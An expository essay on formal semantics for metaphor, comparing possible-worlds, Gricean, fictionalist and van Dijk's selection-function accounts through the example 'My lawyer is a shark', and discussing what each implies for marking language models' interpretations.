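# Formal semantics for metaphor and the evaluation of language models

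## What would it mean to give a metaphor a formal meaning?

Formal semantics is the study of linguistic meaning with the tools of logic and set theory. Its central idea is that one can describe what a sentence means by stating how things must be for the sentence to be true. This works well for "Snow is white" but, at first sight, badly for metaphors. Someone who says "Juliet is the sun" says something false if the words keep their ordinary meanings, yet listeners understand the remark and may agree or disagree with it. Since the 1970s, some philosophers and linguists have tried to extend formal semantics to cover such sentences. Their work now also has a practical use in evaluating language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because marking a model's interpretation of a metaphor as right or wrong requires an account of the right interpretation.

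### A lawyer and a shark

The psychologist Sam Glucksberg discussed the sentence "My lawyer is a shark" in *The psycholinguistics of metaphor* (2003). The sentence is about a lawyer, the metaphor's target, and describes the lawyer as a shark, the source. Terms vary a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* uses "primary subject" or "tenor" for the target, and "secondary subject" or "vehicle" for the source. A listener has to reinterpret only "shark", because "my lawyer" picks out a person in the normal way.

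Read literally, "My lawyer is a shark" means that the lawyer is a fish, but nobody takes it that way. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sam Glucksberg, Speaking Figuratively*, the sentence conveys an image of the lawyer as a predator, without implying that the lawyer has a large jaw, beady eyes or fins. This is the metaphorical reading, and a paraphrase restates it in plainer words. Glucksberg and Haught (2006) described the category that "shark" names here as one of predatory, vicious and aggressive creatures, so a fair paraphrase would be "My lawyer is predatory, vicious and aggressive".

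It is hard to say whether the speaker meant only that, or also that the lawyer notices weakness from a long way off or never rests. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paraphrased "Juliet is the sun" as meaning that Juliet is the warmth of Romeo's world, that his day begins with her, "and so on". Cavell thought the "and so on" was significant because readers can keep finding more meaning in a good metaphor. His paraphrase also relies on new metaphors ("the warmth of his world"). A paraphrase is therefore decent evidence of how someone understood a metaphor, but it doesn't reliably define what the metaphor means.

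### Truth conditions, worlds and intensions

Formal semantics has well-established methods for literal sentences. The textbook *Invitation to Formal Semantics* (Coppock and Champollion, 2024) starts from the conclusions that people draw from what they read. Its example is a sentence on a web page that lists six languages spoken by the actor Natalie Portman. The sentence entails that Portman speaks more than two languages, which means that this must be true if the sentence is true. A reader will probably also conclude that she speaks no Russian, since Russian is missing from the list. This second conclusion is an implicature. It rests on the assumption that a cooperative writer would have mentioned Russian, and the writer could add "and Russian too" without self-contradiction.

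To explain entailments, a theory has to specify the circumstances in which each sentence is true, called the sentence's truth conditions. Someone can know these conditions without knowing whether the sentence is true. For example, one can understand "My lawyer is a pilot" without knowing whether the lawyer has ever flown a plane. Philosophers model the circumstances as possible worlds. In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) described a possible world as "a possible totality of facts, determinate in all respects".

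Lewis defined meaning, or a large part of it, by asking what a meaning does and then looking for something that does it. The meaning of a sentence, together with the facts, determines whether the sentence is true. A function can do this by taking the circumstances as input and returning a truth value. Lewis called such a function the intension of the sentence. Its input includes the time and the speaker as well as a world, because "my lawyer" can refer to different people depending on who says it. The discussion below assumes that the speaker stays the same and that the lawyer is a woman called Dana.

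Words have intensions too, and the intension of a sentence comes from theirs. In the simple version in *Possible Worlds Semantics* (Nolan 2012), the intension of a predicate such as "is a pilot" is a function from each world to the set of things that are pilots there. A name can stand for an individual. A sentence that combines the two is true in a world if the individual belongs to the predicate's set in that world. With three worlds and two people, Dana and Eli, the result might look like this.

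| World | Who is a pilot there | "My lawyer is a pilot" |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Dana and Eli | true |
| w2 | Eli | false |
| w3 | Dana | true |

The right-hand column gives the intension of the sentence for these three worlds. The set {w1, w3} carries the same information. In symbols, it is {w : Dana ∈ pilot(w)}, the set of worlds w in which Dana is a pilot.

The table also shows how entailment works. "Someone is a pilot" is true in w1, w2 and w3, which include every world where "My lawyer is a pilot" is true, so the second sentence entails the first. The reverse fails because in w2 the only pilot is Eli, and "My lawyer is a pilot" is false.

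The joining rule rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Coppock and Champollion compare it with arithmetic. In 6 × (3 + 2), we can replace 3 + 2 with 5 without changing the result, and we don't need a list of answers for every sum. Likewise, a speaker who knows "Dana", "pilot" and the rule can understand sentences that nobody has uttered before. A theory of metaphor that gave up compositionality altogether would need another explanation of how people understand new metaphors.

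### Where the literal intension fails

The same rule assigns "My lawyer is a shark" the set {w : Dana ∈ shark(w)}. In w1, w2 and w3, all the sharks are fish and Dana is a human being, so the sentence is false in all three. It is false in every other ordinary world too, since no person there is a fish. There may be a fairy-tale world in which a shark is a lawyer, but the speaker was not talking about that world.

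The literal entailments are wrong as well. Taken literally, "My lawyer is a shark" entails "My lawyer is a fish", which the speaker would reject. It does not entail "My lawyer is aggressive", because a shark could be placid. A listener who understands the metaphor concludes that the lawyer is aggressive, not that the lawyer is a fish.

Literal truth values also fail to separate good metaphors from nonsense, since both are usually false. Glucksberg describes a series of experiments in which participants saw sentences one at a time and judged whether each was literally true. Some were metaphors, such as "some jobs are jails" and "some surgeons are butchers". Others were scrambled versions, such as "some jobs are butchers" and "some roads are jails". All of these are literally false, so a person who attended only to literal truth should have rejected them equally fast, but people took longer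 to reject the metaphors. The experimenters suspected at first that the words in the real metaphors might simply be more closely associated, so they ran a control with metaphors that people rated as good with "some" and poor with "all". People were slowed down by "some surgeons are butchers" but not by "all surgeons are butchers", which has the same two nouns. Readers evidently register an interpretation that the literal truth values leave out, even when the task asks only about literal truth. We cannot tell from reaction times whether that interpretation is a second set of truth conditions or something looser.

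Semanticists knew for other reasons that intensions are coarse. Lewis pointed out that all tautologies (sentences true in every circumstance, like "Every student is a student") share one intension, though it would be absurd to say that they all mean the same. Distinctions between contents that are true in exactly the same worlds are called hyperintensional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) discusses them. An obvious repair is to let the meaning of a sentence include the intensions of its parts. "Jail" and "butcher" apply to different things, so "some jobs are jails" and "some jobs are butchers" would then differ in meaning. But this repair distinguishes all absurd sentences from one another in the same way, so it does not show that the one about jails is worth saying.

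Calling metaphors "neither true nor false" instead of "false" does not separate the apt from the absurd either. Many metaphors are sortally incorrect: they apply a predicate to a kind of thing it does not fit, as in "the theory grunts". One might hold that such a sentence has no truth value, and Lewis allowed for intensions that are undefined in some or all circumstances. But apt and absurd metaphors would then both be undefined. Van Dijk (1975), in *Formal semantics of metaphorical discourse*, started from this problem and proposed that a sentence that looks sortally incorrect may still receive an interpretation under specific conditions, so his proposal depends on what those conditions are.

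### Metaphors that are literally true

Some metaphors are literally true, so we can't detect every metaphor by looking for obviously false sentences from speakers who seem sane. Reimer and Camp observe in *Metaphor* that John Donne's "No man is an island" is literally true, though trivially so. No human being is a piece of land surrounded by water in w1, w2, w3 or any other ordinary world, so the sentence's column reads true, true, true. "No man is a teapot" has the same column, and in most conversations it is not a metaphor. The column does not include Donne's point that people depend on one another.

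Widening the detector to catch trivial truths as well as falsehoods would cover Donne's line but still miss metaphors that are also informative when read literally. "Anchorage is a cold city" can be an informative remark about either the weather or the inhabitants. Reimer and Camp's "Jesus was a carpenter" may be true and informative on both readings in a single conversation, with the speaker intending both.

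Bailin (1999), in *Man is an island*, defended a weaker link between metaphor and falsity, arguing that a metaphor whose words are true as they stand often still takes some false implication for granted. This is plausible for denials. Denying that people are islands has little point unless someone might have described them as islands, and that description is false. A false implication is harder to find in the remark about Anchorage. A test that works in many cases but not all gives readers a useful clue, but it does not define metaphor.

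### What a theory would have to add

Giving "My lawyer is a shark" its own formal meaning would mean adding another column to the table, with "true" in some ordinary worlds and "false" in others, depending on what Dana is like in each. If Dana is merciless towards opponents in w1 and gentle in w2 and w3, the column should presumably read true, false, false. The sentence would then have entailments in the normal way, and we could ask whether it entails "My lawyer is merciless".

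Filling in the column by hand is easy but explains nothing. The theory has to derive it from the ordinary meanings of the words together with something else, such as similarity between worlds, the context of the conversation, or an analogy between lawyers and sharks. It also has to do this for metaphors that nobody has met before. Reimer and Camp describe several places where the extra step could go. "Shark" might acquire a second intension, which then combines with "my lawyer" by the usual rule. The rule of combination itself might change. Or the sentence might keep its literal meaning, and listeners might work out afterwards what the speaker meant to convey. Donald Davidson, in *What Metaphors Mean*, denied that a metaphor says anything beyond its literal meaning. If he is right, there is no extra column to derive.

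### Three claims about logic and language models

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. It produces whole answers by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The model uses a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations involving billions of adjustable numbers. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers over a vast body of text to improve the model's predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. While the network processes "My lawyer is a shark", it represents each piece of the sentence as lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. Developers do not program in a definition of "shark", a set of possible worlds or a rule of inference.

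The sentence "logic can represent figurative meaning in language models" is ambiguous, so people who argue about it may be arguing about different things. It may mean that a model's activations and operations carry out something like the steps of a formal theory, for instance by linking properties of sharks to properties of lawyers. Good answers alone could not establish this, and one would have to examine the network, because many different computations can lead to the same answer.

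Giving a metaphor a formal meaning could also mean using logic to set the standard for marking a model's answers. Coppock and Champollion regard the ability to draw the right inferences as a hallmark of any system that understands language, human or computer. An examiner could give the model "My lawyer is a shark" and ask whether "My lawyer is aggressive" and "My lawyer has gills" follow. A formal theory would determine which answers are correct, and the examiner would not need to assume anything about what happens inside the network. But the standard is only as good as the theory, and if metaphors have no truth conditions beyond the literal ones, the examiner needs some other ground for preferring "aggressive" to "gills".

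The remaining claim is that a model can translate a metaphor into logical notation. In the lawyer example, this could mean two different things. The model might write Shark(dana), which translates the words literally and leaves the metaphor uninterpreted. A reasoning program that also has the rule that all sharks are fish will then conclude that Dana is a fish. Or the model might write Predatory(dana) ∧ Aggressive(dana), where ∧ means "and". This is more useful, but the model has already interpreted the metaphor, and the notation only records that interpretation.

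Lewis gave a more general warning about translation decades before such programs existed. Some linguists of the time described meanings by translating sentences into an artificial vocabulary of "semantic markers", which Lewis nicknamed Markerese. Lewis objected that a person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. Coppock and Champollion do translate English into a logical language, but their theory also maps the logical expressions to the things and truth values they stand for. A model that produces well-formed formulas has performed the translation, but someone still has to specify what must be true of Dana for Shark(dana) to be true.

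## Do metaphors have truth conditions of their own?

Read as a metaphor, "My lawyer is a shark" seems to be true if the lawyer is merciless and false if she is gentle. Some philosophers assign these truth conditions to the sentence itself, and others to a separate thought that the speaker expresses with it. Davidson rejected both options, and much of the later debate consists of replies to him.

### Davidson: nothing beyond the literal

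In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), Davidson denied that a metaphor has any meaning beyond the literal one. He argued that a good metaphor makes people notice something, but that a joke or a bump on the head can do so too, without stating what they notice. He still thought metaphor as legitimate in science and law as in poetry. In this he rejected the tradition of the logical positivists, who tied meaning to possible observations and, as Reimer and Camp recount, concluded that metaphors only arouse feelings and images.

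Some of Davidson's arguments are against the idea that a word takes on an extended meaning in a metaphor. Suppose that "shark" in the lawyer sentence applies to ruthless people as well as to fish. Then Dana really is a shark, in the new sense, and nothing metaphorical is left. Davidson also imagined teaching a visitor from Saturn the word "floor" by pointing at floors and stamping on them. Later the two of you look back at the Earth from Saturn. Remembering that Dante called the inhabited Earth a small round floor, you nod towards it and say "floor". The visitor might take this for more vocabulary practice and conclude that "floor" also applies to the Earth, or he might understand the metaphor and see the Earth differently. If metaphors gave words new meanings, it would hardly matter which he did, because he would learn a new meaning either way.

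Davidson also argued that if a living metaphor had a second meaning, that meaning should survive as the literal meaning of the dead metaphor. "He was burned up" once made people picture smoke coming out of someone's ears, but now it only means that he was very angry. This argument is weaker than it looks, because perhaps the living metaphor already meant that the man was very angry, and only the pictures it called up have disappeared.

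His most influential argument concerns paraphrase. Davidson argued that a metaphor can bring endless things to our attention, and that many of them are not propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. He compared this to seeing the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck, where no proposition expresses what the viewer has come to see. Camp (2013), in *Metaphor and Varieties of Meaning*, separates two objections. One is that a metaphor's effects are not propositions, so they are the wrong kind of thing to be a meaning. The other is that they come about in the wrong way, because the metaphor merely causes them and hearers may interpret it however they like.

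Camp answers the objection about kind by pointing out that a metaphor can convey a proposition as well as an image. In a discussion about who should chair a university department, someone who says "Sam is a bulldozer" claims, roughly, that Sam is forceful, determined and not very considerate, whatever else the image brings to mind. Hearers also can't interpret a metaphor however they like. Someone who took Romeo's line about Juliet as if it described Achilles or Louis XIV would have misunderstood Romeo. Both answers work best for conversation, where the speaker usually has a purpose that the hearer can identify. Davidson seems to have changed his mind later. *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, his 1986 paper, which Camp cites, gives metaphor as an example of saying something true with a false sentence.

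### Grice and Searle: what the speaker means

The philosopher John Searle had already defended a view of this sort in a 1979 paper also called *Metaphor*. He agreed with Davidson that words and sentences have only their literal meanings, but he thought that the speaker of a metaphor means something else by them. The speaker says a sentence of the form "S is P" and means that S is R. In the lawyer example, P is "a shark" and R might be "merciless". The sentence keeps its literal intension, {w : Dana ∈ shark(w)}, but the speaker's assertion is true in a different set of worlds, {w : Dana ∈ merciless(w)}.

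The philosopher Paul Grice had described how a hearer could get from the sentence to what the speaker means. People in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and suitably informative, expectations that Grice called maxims. In the classical account of metaphor, as Genovesi (2025) summarises it in *Embedded Metaphor & Subsentential Pragmatics*, the hearer notices that the literal statement is false or absurd, assumes that the speaker is still cooperating, and infers what else the speaker could mean. This inferred meaning is an implicature, like the conclusion that Natalie Portman speaks no Russian.

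Searle argued that the speaker of a metaphor makes a claim about its subject alone, not a comparison such as "Dana is like a shark in being merciless". His example was "Richard is a gorilla", which conveys that Richard is fierce, nasty and prone to violence. Searle had heard that real gorillas are shy and sensitive. If so, Richard and gorillas are not alike in being fierce, but the speaker's claim about Richard can still be true. The supposed resemblance helps the hearer work out the claim but is not part of it. By the same reasoning, a study showing that sharks are placid would have no bearing on the claim about Dana.

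Searle conceded that even a feeble metaphor loses something in paraphrase, and that Romeo might mean a range of things by "Juliet is the sun". He still held that a reasonable paraphrase has the same truth conditions as the speaker's assertion.

### Lepore and Stone: metaphors as jokes and hints

Searle assumes that the speaker has a proposition to convey. Lepore and Stone (2010), in *Against Metaphorical Meaning*, deny this, using Grice's own account of meaning. On this account, a speaker who means that it is raining intends the audience to believe it because they recognise that intention. Grice contrasted this with Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod intends her to learn that John is dead, but she can learn it from the head without recognising his intention, so he has not meant that John is dead. The definition has counterexamples, such as a student who tells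 an examiner what the examiner already knows. Lepore and Stone therefore also give a version in which to mean something is to coordinate with the audience on adding it to the conversational record, a running account of what each person has contributed.

Jokes and hints do not fit either definition. In one recorded conversation, a woman drinking Diet Pepsi says she can't remember what the problem with aspartame is, and her friend answers, "It affects your memory." She has to recognise this as a joke and then imagine that aspartame has already affected her memory. The joke ridicules her worry, but the friend has not asserted, in some second sense of his words, that the worry is ridiculous. Similarly, an examiner who tells a student that she might want to look at problem three again is hinting that her answer is wrong, but the student finds the mistake by looking at her paper.

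Lepore and Stone group metaphor with jokes. Their main example is a line by the cartoonist Matt Groening, in which love is a snowmobile that races across the tundra, flips over and pins you underneath. The line made one of them think of how cold air takes your breath away and the other of the speed and the smooth ride, and they regard both responses as valid. The comparison with jokes also improves on Davidson's comparison with a bump on the head, because the audience has to recognise a metaphor as one and actively explore it.

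The parallel with hints fails for the lawyer metaphor, though. Unlike the student, who can check her own paper, someone who has never met Dana can't discover that she is merciless by thinking about sharks. They would believe it only because the speaker vouched for it. Camp makes the general point that the speaker of a metaphor can inform the hearer of something the hearer could not have found out independently. Lepore and Stone's account suits the snowmobile metaphor much better, since most readers can compare it with their own experience of love.

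### Disagreement and denial

People also argue over metaphors. Suppose a colleague replies, "No, she isn't. She let the other side off lightly last year." The colleague is not denying that Dana is a fish. In *Semantic Meaning and Content*, Kwesi (2019) takes such disagreements as evidence that metaphors have propositional content, because two people can agree on a metaphor's literal meaning and still disagree about whether the metaphor is true.

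Lepore and Stone answer that people can use the language of debate without debating any proposition. For example, the magician Penn Jillette told children watching a comedy show that there is no Santa Claus, and the host, Stephen Colbert, asked whether there was a puppy for him to punch. Jillette objected that he preferred to hit puppies with a hammer, but the two men had no real dispute about puppies. So the form of a disagreement is not enough to show that a proposition is in dispute. But the dispute about Dana involves more than its form, since her past conduct is evidence for one side or the other, and a client might choose a different lawyer because of it.

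The fact that hearers can misunderstand a metaphor is less decisive evidence that it has a second meaning. Kwesi observes that we can criticise a hearer who misreads a metaphor, whereas nobody criticises a person who feels no pain after a bump on the head. Lepore and Stone reply that people also miss the point of jokes, and no one concludes that jokes have second meanings. They seem to be right, because criticism presupposes some standard for responding well, but that standard need not be a proposition.

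### Can an open-ended paraphrase be true?

Davidson inferred from the endless list of paraphrases that there is nothing to paraphrase. Kwesi objects that having many contents is different from having none, and borrows supervaluationism, a method philosophers use for vague words like "tall". It counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. For metaphors, Kwesi uses acceptable paraphrases instead of ways of making a sentence precise. With three paraphrases of the lawyer sentence, the result might look like this:

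| "Dana is merciless" | "Dana is aggressive" | "Dana is relentless" | "My lawyer is a shark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | neither |
| false | false | false | false |

An open-ended metaphor can then still have a truth value, but each further paraphrase adds a condition that Dana must meet for the metaphor to be true. If Cavell's "and so on" adds that she never rests and notices weakness from a long way off, the metaphor will be true of hardly any lawyer. The list of acceptable paraphrases needs a limit, and supervaluationism does not provide one.

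Kwesi attaches the metaphorical meaning to the sentence as a whole, without deriving it from the meanings of the words, and compares it with the idiomatic meaning of "She kicked the bucket". The comparison is doubtful because people have to learn idioms one at a time but can understand a metaphor they have never heard before.

### Goodman: inserting "metaphorically"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that a metaphor is true when the same sentence with "metaphorically" inserted is literally true. "My lawyer is a shark" is true as a metaphor if and only if "My lawyer is metaphorically a shark" is literally true. One of Goodman's examples was a painting that is both grey and sad. *Goodman's Metaphorical Exemplification* explains that the painting literally belongs to the class of grey things but not to the class of sad things. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Goodman described metaphor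 as applying a word to new things under the influence of its habitual use. Davidson thought this made the word's two uses too much like the two senses of an ambiguous word.

Goodman's rule is hard to dispute, but it helps only someone who already knows which people are metaphorically sharks. A formal theory has to specify how "metaphorically" turns the ordinary meaning of "shark" into a set of people in each world.

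### Fictionalism: the lawyer in the part of the shark

The philosophers Kendall Walton and David Hills developed fictionalism, the view that the words in a metaphor keep their literal meanings but the speaker uses them to describe a fiction. *Distinguishing two kinds of fictionalism* (Lane, 2024) gives the example "Gert's heart is a lump of coal". Gert's miserly ways make him suitable for a game of make-believe in which his heart is coal, so the sentence is true in that game. Hearers can infer the facts about Gert from the fiction. In possible-worlds notation, we could let f(w) be the fiction that the facts in world w make appropriate. "My lawyer is a shark" is then metaphorically true in w if and only if Dana is literally a shark in f(w).

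This account gives the metaphor truth conditions without giving "shark" a new meaning, but it has unwanted entailments. If Dana is a shark in the fiction, she is also a fish in it, so "My lawyer is a fish" should be metaphorically true too. Lane extends the objection to synonyms. Someone might say that the wine region of Napa is a violin but Oakland is a fiddle, meaning that Napa is fancy and Oakland is down-to-earth. A violin and a fiddle are the same instrument, so no ordinary fiction contains one without the other.

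A fictionalist could reply that the words "violin" and "fiddle" call up different fictions. Lane answers with sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "Mother is a stone, but she's never been a rock", said of a mother who was cold and unreliable. In a single fiction she would have to be a stone and not a rock, which is hard to imagine. Lane's example of a joke that "kills" an audience without leaving it dead is weaker, because "kill" has an established sense for successful comedy, so this may be plain ambiguity. The "fiddle" example is harder to explain as ambiguity, because "fiddle" has no established sense that applies to cities.

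The synonyms are also a problem for Goodman's rule. "Violin" and "fiddle" have the same intension, so if "metaphorically" worked on intensions alone, anything that is metaphorically a violin would also be metaphorically a fiddle.

Lane keeps one part of fictionalism, the claim that imagination helps people understand metaphors. The evidence is that many autistic people rarely engage in pretend play and also find metaphors difficult, although researchers have proposed other explanations, such as difficulty reasoning about other people's minds. This evidence may help explain how hearers arrive at an interpretation, but it does not show that the interpretation is about a fiction.

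### The scope argument

In "If my lawyer is a shark, the other side will settle", the speaker does not claim that the lawyer is a shark, either literally or metaphorically. Yet "shark" keeps its metaphorical meaning inside the "if" clause, and that meaning affects whether the whole sentence is true. On the simplest logical treatment, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Dana | The other side | Literal reading | Metaphorical reading |
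|---|---|---|---|
| merciless | settles | true | true |
| merciless | refuses | true | false |
| gentle | refuses | true | true |

Every row of the literal column is true because Dana is never a fish. For the same reason, "If my lawyer is a shark, the other side will refuse" would also be literally true in every row, although the two remarks plainly conflict when understood as being about Dana's character. In more refined theories of "if", the truth of the whole sentence depends on the closest worlds in which the "if" clause is true. On the literal reading, those would be worlds in which a fish practises law, which are irrelevant to what the speaker means.

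The philosopher Catherine Wearing used such cases against the Gricean view. As Genovesi sets out her argument, implicatures cannot arise inside a clause of a larger sentence but metaphorical readings can, so metaphorical readings are not implicatures. Wearing concluded that they are part of what the speaker says. Genovesi quotes François Recanati, who supports the first premise on the grounds that a hearer infers an implicature from the fact that the speaker has said something, and a speaker who only puts a clause after "if" has not yet said anything. Contextualists accept Wearing's conclusion and hold that context adjusts what "shark" contributes before the words combine.

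The argument is a problem for every view on which the sentence has only its literal meaning. Searle could say that the speaker utters one whole conditional and means another, but he would then have to explain how the hearer knows to reinterpret only the "if" clause. Lepore and Stone discuss Donne's "No man is an island", where the metaphor is in the scope of "no". They suggest that the reader imagines people as places once and for all, then takes Donne's words literally in that imagined landscape, which has no islands. This fits Donne, who goes on to describe every man as a piece of the continent. But in the lawyer sentence, only the shark is imagined, while the settlement involves real money.

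They treat "Does Chris really think no man is an island?" differently, by revising the meaning of "think". On their account, Chris thinks so if Chris endorses the similarities that he or she finds when considering the metaphor. "Island" keeps its literal meaning, but the truth of the report depends on what the metaphor brings to Chris's mind. "Doubt" and "hope" would presumably need similar revisions.

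### Implicatures inside clauses

Genovesi defends the Gricean view by rejecting Recanati's restriction. In "If some of the representatives left the room, others stayed to listen," the word "some" literally means at least one, which allows for all of them leaving, but then nobody would have stayed. A hearer therefore reads it as "some but not all" within the "if" clause. Linguists disagree about whether this reading of "some" is an implicature, so an example with irony is more persuasive: "If you come up with another brilliant idea like that, you're fired!" The employer means a foolish idea, and the irony is confined to the "if" clause because the threat of dismissal is serious.

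If Genovesi is right, the scope argument does not show that metaphorical content is part of what the speaker says. But he then has to explain how hearers work out this content when nobody has asserted the clause containing the metaphor, and how the content combines with the rest of the sentence.

Genovesi answers the calculation problem by saying that a phrase can be enough to start the inference. The hearer notices that the literal reading of "is a shark" would make the remark pointless, goes through the properties commonly associated with sharks, and selects those that fit the conversation. Falsity alone can't be the signal, since people often put false clauses after "if". In "If Anchorage is a cold city, you'll find it hard to make friends there", the clause may even be literally true. A hearer chooses the metaphorical reading because friendship has more to do with the inhabitants than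 with the weather. Genovesi allows for this by counting irrelevance as a trigger, but he gives no exact rule for recognising it or for choosing among the associations.

He has a more precise answer to the problem of combination. Semanticists sort meanings into types according to what they can combine with. A predicate like "is a shark" has the type ⟨e,t⟩, meaning it takes an individual and returns a truth value. Any property P that the hearer infers also has this type, so the literal conditional, shark(dana) → settle, becomes P(dana) → settle, and "if" works the same way whether P comes from the dictionary or from an inference. This is sound, but the types guarantee only that the inferred property will fit into the sentence. "Is merciless" and "has gills" have the same type, so the calculation alone must select between them.

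Genovesi argues that the speaker means the inferred content without saying it, because the content varies with the hearer and the speaker can withdraw it. A contextualist who chose the same property would fill in the last column of the table above the same way. The two sides disagree about how to classify the content, but their disagreement does not affect whether the conditional is true.

### Marking an interpretation right or wrong

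If Davidson (1978) is right, a language model that infers "My lawyer is merciless" from "My lawyer is a shark" makes a mistake. An examiner could still ask what the metaphor brings to mind, but Davidson held that every test for metaphor requires taste, so the marks would reflect the judges' taste. Lepore and Stone leave room for rejecting clearly bad answers. They accept that someone who took "Man is a wolf" to mean that men are vegetarians would lack background knowledge we expect people to have. An examiner who shared their view could reject "My lawyer has gills" for missing the point and accept several different good answers.

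On Searle's view, the correct answer is what the speaker meant, so a test question has to include enough of the conversation to identify it. "Juliet is the sun" would be a poor test item without Romeo or the play. Contextualists and Genovesi need the same information, and their theories also provide answers for metaphors inside "if" clauses. With Kwesi's method, the examiner would sometimes have to accept "neither true nor false" as the correct answer.

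Goodman's rule could help with wording a question, since asking whether Dana is "metaphorically a shark" excludes the literal reading, but it would not supply the answer. Under fictionalism, the question would have to be about the real Dana. Dana is a fish in the fiction, so an examiner who marked everything true there as correct would accept a wrong answer. Lane's examples are also evidence against the common shortcut of creating new test items by replacing words with synonyms. Changing "Mother is a stone" to "Mother is a rock" can turn a remark about coldness into praise for reliability, which would make the old answer wrong.

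## How can possible worlds give a metaphor truth conditions?

To fill in the metaphorical column for "My lawyer is a shark", a theory has to derive a set of people in each world from the ordinary meaning of "shark". Van Dijk (1975) did this by dropping some features of a word's meaning so that the word covers more things. The philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu instead changed the link between what a word applies to in one world and what it applies to in another.

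### Predicates and their regions

Van Dijk borrowed a framework from the logicians Richmond Thomason and Bas van Fraassen, in which a sentence is true or false only if its predicate can sensibly describe its subject. The possible objects that a predicate can sensibly describe, truly or falsely, make up its region. A possible object is a role made up of properties, such as "boy" or "happy boy", that an individual can fill. "Happy boy" is a possible object because some possible world contains a happy boy. "Happy table" is not a possible object, at least in worlds with our laws of nature, because only things with emotions can be happy and only animate things have emotions.

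Van Dijk's example is "The boy is ill", said of a boy called Peter. We first check whether boys lie in the region of "ill", written E(ill), which they do because they are organisms. The sentence is then true if and only if Peter's place in the space of possible objects, loc(Peter), lies in I(ill), the part of E(ill) that contains those who are ill. If Peter is in E(ill) but outside I(ill), the sentence is false. A typewriter is outside the region, so a sentence that attributes a headache to a typewriter is neither true nor false.

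Negation helps to distinguish sortally incorrect sentences from false ones. The negation of a false sentence is true, but van Dijk held that the negation of a sortally incorrect sentence is also sortally incorrect. "The circle is square" is therefore false rather than sortally incorrect, since "The circle is not square" is true.

Van Dijk found "The theory grunts" stranger than "The horse grunts", because a horse could grunt and keep practically all its other properties, while a theory would first have to become a concrete object with some way of making sounds. He measured how badly a predicate fits its subject by counting the predicates it entails that do not apply to that subject. "Argues" entails "thinks" and "speaks", and neither applies to horses. "Grunts" entails nothing of this kind, so "The horse is arguing" is more incorrect than "The horse grunts".

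This definition compares two predicates applied to one subject, so it does not rank the horse against the theory, although we could count the misfits for each subject in the same way. The count also needs a fixed list of predicates, because any predicate entails endlessly many others if we allow combinations like "thinks or is made of wood". Even with such a list, the measure would not distinguish good metaphors from bad ones. "The theory grunts" is badly incorrect, but it could be a good metaphor if the theory labours towards an obvious conclusion.

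### A wider predicate

On van Dijk's account, the speaker of a metaphor uses a predicate F in a wider sense, F′, for one occasion, so that the metaphor changes neither the dictionary meaning of the word nor which objects are possible. A fairy tale does change which objects are possible, so its flowers can literally talk. A selection function takes F and returns more general predicates by dropping some of its features. For instance, "girl" has the features human, female and young. Dropping "young" gives "female", and dropping "female" as well gives "human". Dropping only "female" gives "youngster". Because the result depends on which feature is kept, the function needs a subscript r for the feature that stays constant.

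The remaining features must be typical, meaning that other things of the same general kind lack them or have them to a less remarkable degree. Pigs have four legs, but so do many other animals, so nobody calls a person a pig for having legs. The community only has to believe that a feature is typical, so pigs need not really be especially fat. The feature must also be one that the target might have lacked. Flowers grow, but calling a girl a flower does not convey that she grows, because she would grow anyway.

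Van Dijk wrote *F for a predicate in metaphorical use, a for the thing it describes and V for the function that gives truth values, with 1 for "true". His condition was roughly this:

V(*Fa) = 1 if and only if

- (i) V(Fa) = ?
- (ii) there is an F′ such that F′ ∈ s_r(F)
- (iii) V(F′a) = 1

The question mark in (i) most likely stands for "indeterminate", meaning that a lies outside the region of F. Under (ii), the selection function must supply a wider predicate, and under (iii) that predicate must be true of a. The metaphor is false if the wider predicate is not true of a, and neither true nor false if the selection function supplies no predicate.

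Someone might say of Peter, "He is a bear." Bears are animals, furry and strong. If we keep only "strong", then F′ is "strong" and the metaphor has the intension {w : Peter ∈ strong(w)}. It is true in the worlds where Peter is strong and false in the others. Similarly, "shark" could yield "merciless", which would supply the column needed for the lawyer sentence.

However, the first clause is a problem even for van Dijk's own example. "Peter is not a bear" is plainly true, so by the negation test "Peter is a bear" is false rather than indeterminate, and van Dijk called it false later in the paper. On the most likely reading of the clause, the bear metaphor therefore cannot be true however strong Peter is, and neither can the lawyer metaphor, for the same reason. This must be an oversight, because van Dijk had listed metaphors that are merely false among the facts a theory has to explain.

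Replacing the clause with V(Fa) ≠ 1 would allow false sentences as well as indeterminate ones, but it would still exclude metaphors that are literally true, such as "Jesus was a carpenter". Van Dijk also accepted such cases, and mentioned a sentence in which "king" could mean either a real king or a bossy superior. It seems better to drop the clause. The clause helps a hearer to detect a metaphor, but the asterisk already marks the predicate as metaphorical, and the other two clauses assign the truth value. Without the clause, the metaphor would also be true of a strong real bear, but this is harmless.

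The idea that F′ is more general than F is harder to repair. Van Dijk required that whatever is F must also be F′. This holds for "girl" and "female", but a newborn bear is a bear without being strong, so under this requirement the selection function can't select "strong" for "bear". Van Dijk also allowed the function to select contingent features, such as strength, but these do not follow from the intension of "bear". The theory therefore has to add a record of what people believe about bears.

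It still handles the entailments that Lane criticised better than fictionalism does. It drops the features of sharks that only fish have, so "My lawyer is a shark" no longer entails "My lawyer is a fish". The selection function works on predicates rather than intensions, so it could return different features for "violin" and "fiddle". The wider predicate can also appear in an "if" clause, just as the original can.

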